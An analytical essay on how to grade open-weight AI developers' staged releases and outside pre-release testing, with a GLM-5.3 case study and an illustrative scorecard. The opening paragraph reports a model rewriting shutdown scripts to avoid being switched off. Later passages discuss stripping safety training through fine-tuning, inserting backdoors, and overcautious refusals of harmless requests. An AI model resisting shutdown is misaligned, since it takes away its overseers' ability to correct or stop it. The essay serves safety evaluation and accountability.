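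Filters around the model can distort the comparison even more. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) tested DeepSeek's open-weight model through a service, with and without extra guardrails. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without the guardrails and 12% with them. A rater who saw only those two numbers might think they came from different models. The tester should therefore use the service with the filters off, or at least record which filters were on.

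Questions used to compare two versions of a model should concentrate on subjects the developer might have changed, such as refusals and attack writing. Questions about famous software would not distinguish GLM-5.2 from GLM-5.3 well, because the two share a base model and have probably memorised much of the same code. Irregular reviewed GLM-5.3's successful attempts to find flaws planted in open-source code and found that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the runs it examined.

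A difference in answers too large for chance or filters to explain is good evidence that the model changed. Similar answers are weaker evidence that it did not, because a small amount of training on one subject can leave answers on other subjects unchanged. A rater should treat a well-documented match as support for the claim that testers saw the released model, but as weaker support than a matching hash.

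### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires some developers to disclose outside testing. The law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Its heavier requirements apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

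The law requires a large developer that deploys a new frontier model to publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. Letting others copy or modify a model counts as deployment, so publishing weights triggers the duty, while giving a tester access does not. The law does not require outside testing, so a developer can comply by reporting that no outsider took part.

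SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable ones made in good faith. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. For a company that only just qualifies as large, the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2% of its annual revenue, so reputational damage probably matters more. A large developer can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes if it keeps the full version for five years.

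New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended in 2026 and now follows California's approach. It too focuses on developers with more than $500 million in revenue and covers third-party evaluation in their disclosures. Penalties for failing to report or making false statements can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws mainly give raters a dated statement that a covered company has strong reason not to falsify. The statement is still the developer's own, so until someone else confirms it, it deserves half credit if it is specific and none if it is vague. If a covered company advertises outside testing in its launch post but reports little or none in its legal disclosure, the rater should believe the disclosure.

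Many open-weight developers fall outside both laws' heavier duties. Z.ai's 2025 revenue was probably far below the threshold, and neither state could easily collect a fine from a company in Beijing. A rater should not take points from a small developer for omitting a disclosure that the law did not require.

### How the evidence goes wrong

Confidentiality agreements are the most frustrating problem, because a tester bound by one and an organisation that never tested the model may both decline to comment. The rater should ask the developer for a waiver that covers only whether the test took place, its dates, the kind of access, and whether the developer could change the report. None of these reveals a trade secret or a dangerous detail. A developer that refuses this waiver should get at most half credit for its testing claim.

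The agreement may also affect what a published report contains. METR was able to tell readers that OpenAI had to approve its account of the gpt-oss review, so they could judge the account with that in mind. If a report doesn't mention approval, the rater should ask whether it was required, because some agreements may prevent testers from disclosing the agreement itself.

Testers described as external are sometimes contractors working under the developer's direction. A developer can also pay for testing without directing it. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's assessment, but Concordia AI says that it designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that they had agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. A rater can ask any tester about each of these points. If the testers only ran the developer's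 own test script and returned the scores, the rater should count their work as the developer's own testing.

Concordia AI's statement is good, detailed evidence of independence, but it does not give the dates of the tests. The report appeared in November 2026 and compares DeepSeek's model with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced on 14 August. The "0813" in the DeepSeek model's name appears to mean 13 August, so at least part of the comparison was probably done after the model was available. A rater should not count the testing as pre-release access unless Concordia AI or DeepSeek supplies earlier dates.

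A developer's wording usually shows when testers had an early checkpoint. OpenAI wrote that METR evaluated "an earlier checkpoint" of GPT-4.5, and Anthropic gave AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, according to miclchen. Raters should not penalize such honest wording. The test still counts as confirmed for the version tested. For the released version, it deserves half credit if the developer explains what it changed afterwards, and no credit otherwise.

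After the weights are out, a developer may also describe an ordinary delay as a safety hold. The rater can look for the earliest dated mention of the safety reason. If the launch notice, archived copies of it and news reports from that week all omit the reason, and it first appears in an interview months later, the developer probably added it afterwards. Internal documents could prove otherwise, but the developer has to produce them.

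Leaks are easier to prove after the official release than before it. Fake files often circulate under a famous model's name, but once the real weights are public, anyone can compare their hash with that of a suspected leak. If the hashes match and the suspected leak was uploaded before the official release, the hold failed. A converted copy will have a different hash, but an upload date before the official release can still show that the weights leaked. For GLM-5.3, Hugging Face links to 37 compressed versions made by others, so a rater can check 37 upload dates.

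### GLM-5.3, claim by claim

| Claim | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai announced the hold before it began | Same-day reports by Reuters and Axios | Confirmed |
| The weights stayed private for at least 11 days | noze's check on 18 August, the date on Hugging Face, and no known leak | Confirmed |
| GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release | Tests by CAISI and Irregular | Confirmed |
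| Z.ai and outside teams found 2,436 flaws in other people's software | A public register and the names of the teams | Checkable detail |
| Only verified users could use the most sensitive functions | Z.ai's description of its access programme | Checkable detail |
| Partners tested the model's safety during the hold | Z.ai's statement | Merely asserted |
| Z.ai carried out two weeks of full safety assessment | Z.ai's statement | Merely asserted |
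| Z.ai strengthened the safeguards during the hold | Z.ai's statement | Merely asserted |

The announcement is the best-documented part. Both Axios and Baptista and Chen reported the planned hold and its safety reason on 14 August, so Z.ai can't have invented the reason afterwards.

The evidence for the model's capability is also good. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Z.ai's exact benchmark scores deserve only half credit. Z.ai describes its methods in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, but nobody is known to have reproduced every figure.

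A rater can ask the software's maintainers to confirm the 53 flaws that Z.ai had made public at launch, but can't do this for those still under embargo. The severity ratings are also uncertain. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* describes 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high in severity, while noze, which read the register itself, describes the same number as critical or high. The rater should use the register and ask Z.ai how it defined the categories.

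*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), an unsigned article on ChinaTechNews, names eight organisations that worked with Z.ai: Tsinghua University, Nankai University, Qi An Xin, Venustech, Tencent Xuanwu Lab, DarkNavy, CyberKunlun and Cloudbreak. The two universities are also among the register's main contributors. Clouditera Security, the largest contributor, does not appear in the article, unless "Cloudbreak" is another translation of its name. The article is a weak source, but a rater could write to the eight organisations to check whether they worked with Z.ai.

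ChinaTechNews calls this work red-teaming, which normally means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, but the result it reports is a count of flaws in other software. Z.ai had already announced that count at launch, so the work came before the hold. The work shows that partners used Z.ai's models, but not that anyone looked for dangers in GLM-5.3.

Verified access gets half credit because outsiders could check it. An unverified subscriber could ask the service for help with an exploit and record the response, though a single refusal would not show that the restriction was reliable.

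After the release, Z.ai executive Li Zixuan said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety assessment because of the model's cyber skills, according to IT Home. The Straits Times later repeated that Z.ai had delayed the release for additional safety testing. Neither report names a tester, a method or a result, so the second source does not improve the grade. If one partner confirmed the dates and the kind of access it had, the claim that partners tested the model would earn full credit instead of none. A published summary of the assessment would earn half credit for the claim about Z.ai's own work.

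Some users have noticed stricter refusals, including one on Hugging Face who complained that GLM-5.3 refused more often than GLM-5.2 and that its refusals were worded like Claude's. However, the model refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Both reports could be right if the model refuses harmless requests but complies with well-constructed malicious ones. A comparison with GLM-5.2 cannot show when Z.ai made the change, which may have been before the launch.

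Saved answers from the preview could show whether Z.ai strengthened the model's refusals during the hold. Subscribers used GLM-5.3 from 14 August, and anyone who kept their requests and the replies can run the same requests on the published weights. Filters on the service can only add refusals, so if the weights refuse clearly more often than the filtered service did in mid-August, with the same settings, Z.ai almost certainly strengthened the model's refusals. If the weights refuse less often, the filters alone could explain the difference, and the claim would still earn no credit.

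## Turning the evidence into points

After grading the evidence, a rater can score releases. Several published scorecards cover open-weight developers, but they give little or no credit for staged release.

### What existing scorecards reward

The Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July, uses evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. One indicator covers whether independent experts get meaningful access to test a model before its public release, and another covers whether third parties check the developer's own evaluations. No indicator covers the order or timing of a release. A developer that held back its weights for a month would get credit for the delay only if a reviewer considered it under a broader heading.

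The Institute sets no fixed weights, so nobody can say exactly how many points an outside test adds. If a reviewer weighted the six risk-assessment indicators equally, the one on pre-release testing would make up a sixth of that domain and a thirty-sixth of the overall score. Moving from an F (0 points) to an A (4.0) on it would raise the overall score by 0.11. Z.ai's score would rise from 0.88 to 0.99, just short of a D.

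The Future of Life Institute has recorded public weights as both a strength and a weakness. Its 2025 evidence sheet *Providing Deep Model Access to Safety Researchers* lists them as a form of access for researchers. Another sheet (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists the public weights of Z.ai's GLM-4.6 as having no tamper-resistant safeguards. Both entries are accurate, and the 2026 edition still has indicators for both subjects. With equal weighting, the safeguards indicator could lower a developer's overall score by at most 0.07 points, and the indicator on supporting outside research could raise it by at most 0.17. In practice, the reviewers gave both DeepSeek and Z.ai an F in the domain that includes outside research. Neither sheet records what a developer did before publishing, so a company that tested for three months would get the same entries as one that published immediately.

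The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Under the evidence grades used here, that assumption would give full credit to claims that companies only assert. The Institute's company survey partly makes up for this by asking about each outside evaluator's financial and governance ties to the developer and commercial dependence on it. Five of the nine companies answered, including Z.ai. The reviewers also treated payment by the developer as a limit on a tester's independence, which is stricter than the independence test used here.

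None of the five releases scored below was a flagship in that edition. The reviewers assessed OpenAI on GPT-5.5 and Z.ai on GLM-5, and Moonshot AI and Thinking Machines were not among the nine companies.

Other ratings would miss most staged releases too. The non-profit SaferAI ranks companies' published safety frameworks, and last updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. A framework that promised to stage releases might gain points, but SaferAI would have no reason to notice a hold that a company announced for a single model. Z.ai has not published a framework. The Institute's index borrows SaferAI's headings, one of which covers continuous monitoring throughout a model's life. An open-weight developer would lose points there however carefully it staged the release, because it cannot monitor copies of its model.

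Zach Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch, his site on how companies try to avert catastrophic risks, in September 2025, so it covers no 2026 releases. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers published in October 2023 and May 2024, measures disclosure, so a developer could presumably gain points by documenting a release stage, but not just by holding one.

### What RAND's review adds

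The review by Paskov and colleagues, which the research organisation RAND published in May 2026, is closer to what a rater of open-weight developers needs. They call their approach proportional evaluation and label its four criteria PE1 to PE4. Only one of the 37 model families they reviewed met all four. They say "most" met none, which means at least 19, so at most 17 met some but not all.

If developers' own evaluations are this weak, a release stage or an outside tester is more likely to find something the developers missed. In the formula for the value of a stage, p would then be closer to the starting case's 5% than to the 1% that thorough testing would leave.

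The finding is also a reason to give half points instead of scoring pass-or-fail. A rater who required all four criteria would have given 36 of the 37 families a zero, and developers would have had little reason to improve on one criterion at a time.

A rater could not easily fill the gap by testing every model family. Casper and colleagues point out that tampering tests are particularly hard to run across many models because fine-tuning takes so much computing. For the foreseeable future, a rater will depend on the testing that developers and outside testers have already done.

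### Five releases and eight tests

The table shows scores for GPT-2, gpt-oss, Inkling, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on the four staging tests and the four outside-access tests. The rater multiplies the result of each test by its evidence grade (1, 0.5 or 0), so the maximum is eight points. The tests and this scoring method are illustrations, not an existing standard.

Here, a stage is a period when the developer has announced a model but is still withholding its weights. The grade applies to the fact the points depend on. For example, the purpose points depend on whether the developer gave a safety reason in advance, so a same-day news report confirms this even if the reason was insincere.

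| Test | GPT-2 | gpt-oss | Inkling | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staging: gate | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Staging: purpose | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Staging: time | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Staging: consequence | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Staging total** | **3** | **2.5** | **0** | **1** | **1.5** |
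| Access: depth | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access: time | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access: independence | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Access: consequence | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| **Access total** | **1.75** | **1.25** | **0.25** | **0** | **0** |
| **Total out of 8** | **4.75** | **3.75** | **0.25** | **1** | **1.5** |

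GPT-2 passes the gate test because only OpenAI and its four partners had the full-size weights, and outsiders who wanted the model had to rebuild it. The stage was long enough because the partners finished the studies OpenAI had named. They had the full model for more than 20 working days, but this is OpenAI's account, so the points for depth and time of access count half. The independence points depend on whether the partners published their own papers, and also count half until a rater has collected those papers.

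OpenAI said in advance that it was holding back gpt-oss for safety reasons. It published the methods of its worst-case study but not the dates, so the claim that it did this work during the delay earns half credit. METR's account confirms most of the other claims, including that OpenAI published results for a version of the model with only the refusals removed. Those results help readers distinguish a model that refuses to answer from one that can't.

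Inkling gets no points for staged release because Thinking Machines published the weights at launch. Its only half point is for reporting what its four testers concluded. The company named the testers, but none appears to have confirmed the result, so it doesn't get the full point.

Kimi K3 gets the gate point that any secure hosted preview would get. GLM-5.3 gets that point too, plus half a point for its published safety reason. It doesn't get the half point for time because Z.ai only asserts that it did the safety work planned for the two weeks. It gets nothing for outside access because Z.ai does not say what access its partners had or what they found.

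### Where two fair raters could differ

The largest disagreement is likely to be over gpt-oss. OpenAI postponed the launch, and ordinary users couldn't try the model in the meantime. A rater who doesn't consider this a staged release would remove all 2.5 staging points, leaving gpt-oss with 1.25, below GLM-5.3. It seems fairer to count the delay, because OpenAI held back finished weights for a public safety reason, as Z.ai did a year later. Unlike OpenAI, Z.ai sold subscriptions to its model during the hold, but that doesn't make a hold safer.

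A rater could also mark GPT-2 down for the gate, since the public could download the three smaller versions and OpenAI could not see what people did with them. GPT-2 could lose another half point because OpenAI's detector never reached the accuracy OpenAI had called necessary, which suggests that nine months was too short. Together, these deductions would bring GPT-2 down to 3.75, level with gpt-oss. But if the partners' own papers confirmed what access they had, GPT-2 would rise to 6.

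RedMonk (2026), a firm that analyses the software industry, says OpenAI "relented" over GPT-2 after nine months, which suggests that it gave in. OpenAI presented the last release as the end of a plan. The score is the same either way, because the purpose test depends on what OpenAI published in advance and the consequence test depends on what it published afterwards.

The last three places are much less secure:

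- A rater who graded only the length of GLM-5.3's hold, and ignored whether anyone used the time for safety work, would restore half a point and give it 2.
- If Moonshot kept the independence point for the British and American test it did not ask for, Kimi K3 would also score 2.
- Inkling-Small came out two weeks after Inkling, and Thinking Machines had said that it was still testing the model. If this was safety testing, a rater who scored the smaller model could add a gate point and half a point for purpose, for a total of 1.75.

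Any of the three developers could therefore come third after one defensible change to the scoring. A ranking based on these totals would reflect the rater's choices more than the developers' conduct.

### Recounting under other rules

The next table keeps the same judgements but recounts the points under four different rules. The first accepts every developer statement as true, as the Future of Life Institute has to. The second gives credit only for confirmed claims. The third leaves out models that did not lead the open-weight field in a dangerous capability. The fourth lets staging and outside access substitute for each other by counting only the higher of the two scores, for a maximum of four.

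| Release | Original score | All statements believed | Confirmed claims only | Leading models only | Higher of staging and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.75 | 6 | 3.5 | 4.75 | 3 |
| gpt-oss | 3.75 | 4.5 | 3 | Not scored | 2.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inkling | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | Not scored | 0.25 |

The order is the same in every column, but this is weaker support than it appears because every column starts from the same judgements. If gpt-oss were judged to have no stage, it would fall to 1 point when only confirmed claims count, behind GLM-5.3 and tied for third with Kimi K3. The most robust results are GPT-2's first place and the gap in outside access between OpenAI's two releases and the others.

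If a rater ignores unconfirmed claims, GPT-2, whose developer gave the most detail about its partners, loses 1.25 points, more than any other release. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 lose nothing. Giving no credit for checkable detail would discourage developers from providing it, so the half grade is worth keeping even though it rewards claims that nobody has checked.

GPT-2's first place shows that OpenAI ran a better-documented release process in 2019 than most open-weight developers have since. But it isn't evidence that the delay did much good, because a model of the same size and similar quality could be downloaded before the last stage.

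The third recount depends on what counts as leading. GPT-2 led when its staged release began, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 both led the open-weight field in cyber capability. Inkling and gpt-oss did not lead. OpenAI found that on most of its biology evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to an adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss. Only three releases remain, and gpt-oss loses its points even though OpenAI tested it more thoroughly than Moonshot or Z.ai are known to have tested their models. A rater who wants to show which developers test well should publish the scores of all five releases and mark which ones counted.

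If the rater measured the frontier by closed models instead, the result would depend on an arbitrary number of days. The research institute Epoch AI finds that the most capable open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of task a model can complete. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka counts the days open-weight models take to match closed models' earlier scores. He put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

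With a limit of 90 days, neither model would count as near the frontier. With 100 days only K3.1 Pro would, and with 180 days both would. A company could move its model across any of these limits by choosing when to publish, because the gap grows each time the company waits while a closed competitor releases something better.

A limit based on how far a model trails closed models can also exempt a dangerous model. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, so a three-month limit would have exempted it. Yet in October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases. Mozilla had published these fixes but had not yet shipped them to users.

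Either way, few developers would be affected at any one time. The timeline of key open-weight models in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four models for January to August 2026, three from Z.ai (GLM-5, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3) and one from Moonshot (Kimi K3). A scorecard that covered only the leaders would in effect have rated two Chinese companies this year, which is a good reason to publish the rule for choosing models before anyone knows which developers it will select.

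Adding the two scores gives a developer a reason to do both staging and outside testing. Counting only the higher score would reflect the overlap between them and remove some double counting, since GPT-2 gets half a point under both consequence tests partly for the same report. But a developer with 2.5 points for staging would then gain nothing from outside testing unless it earned more than 2.5 points, and no release in the table earned that much for access. A rater worried about double counting could instead drop one of the consequence tests, which would give GPT-2 4.25 points and gpt-oss 3.25 and leave the order unchanged.

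### How to collect points without making a release safer

Suppose a developer has finished an open-weight model and wants four weeks to sign up companies that will host it. It announces a safety hold and promises to delay releasing the weights if testers find that the model can plan and carry out a biological attack entirely on its own. It says it will use the time to review its documentation and run a test. It then hires a sympathetic laboratory and gives it 20 working days with the ordinary service, where the model refuses most dangerous questions. The laboratory publishes a favorable report, and the developer publishes a response and the weights.

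| Test | Points as the tests are written | Points after the checks below |
|---|---|---|
| Staging: gate | 1 | 1 |
| Staging: purpose | 1 | 0.5 |
| Staging: time | 1 | 0.5 |
| Staging: consequence | 1 | 0.5 |
| Access: depth | 0 | 0 |
| Access: time | 1 | 0 |
| Access: independence | 0.5 | 0 |
| Access: consequence | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6.5 | 2.5 |

The developer scores 6.5 out of 8, higher than any of the five real releases, although nobody has learned anything about the danger. The evidence grades do not prevent this, because everything the developer claims is true and the laboratory can confirm it.

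The depth test catches the main trick, but a developer that fails it loses only one point. The depth score should therefore cap the scores on the other access tests, so that a release with no points for depth gets none for access. Of the five real releases, the cap would lower only Inkling's total, from 0.25 to 0. A rater could waive the cap if the tester's records show that the model refused none of the questions.

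The developer's condition is also empty. A rater can check this by asking whether the best closed model would have triggered it. If not, the condition would be unlikely to stop an open-weight model that trails by about four months. A promise to wait if the model completes The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, in at least half its attempts would pass this check, because the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten. The empty condition should count as no condition, which halves the scores for purpose and consequence.

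The time score is also halved, because the work the developer named omits the obvious test of what the model does without its refusals. That leaves 2.5 points, which is still more than GLM-5.3 scored, because the imaginary company published its results and Z.ai did not. A rater may reasonably be uncomfortable with that result.

A developer could also tell testers to try one fine-tuning recipe and train the model to resist it. Tse and colleagues list fine-tuning, steering, model editing, pruning, quantisation, distillation, merging and inserting backdoors among the ways people can change released weights, and report that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across this range. A rater can guard against developers preparing for a known test by giving the full depth point only if the testers chose their own methods.

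A developer could also game the tests by publishing a well-tested model, following it a few weeks later with a more capable update that nobody outside has examined, and advertising the first model's score for both. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that an evaluation covers one specific version, and that a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing are enough to remove a model's safety training. Outsiders will make such versions whatever the developer does, but the developer controls its own releases. A rater should therefore score each new set of weights the developer publishes separately and let the old score lapse. Comparing file hashes, as described earlier, would expose a developer that quietly replaced the tested files under the same name.

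Some companies may not need to invent a delay because they already hold weights back for commercial reasons. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, RedMonk found that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights is growing overall, and that the reasons are shifting from safety review to commercial judgement. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. A rater who gave points for longer delays would have rewarded Meta for this change. Under the staging tests, a purely commercial delay earns only the gate point.

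A developer might also announce that it will publish weights, collect praise for its careful preview and never publish them. Mozilla labels such models "Weights promised, not shipped" in its chart of the leading systems. A rater should also mark them separately and leave the score blank until the weights are out. If the developer drops the plan for commercial reasons, the model is a closed one and the staging tests do not apply. If it cancels because a tester found something dangerous and publishes that finding, it should still get its points, including the full point for consequence, because the stage is meant to catch such dangers.
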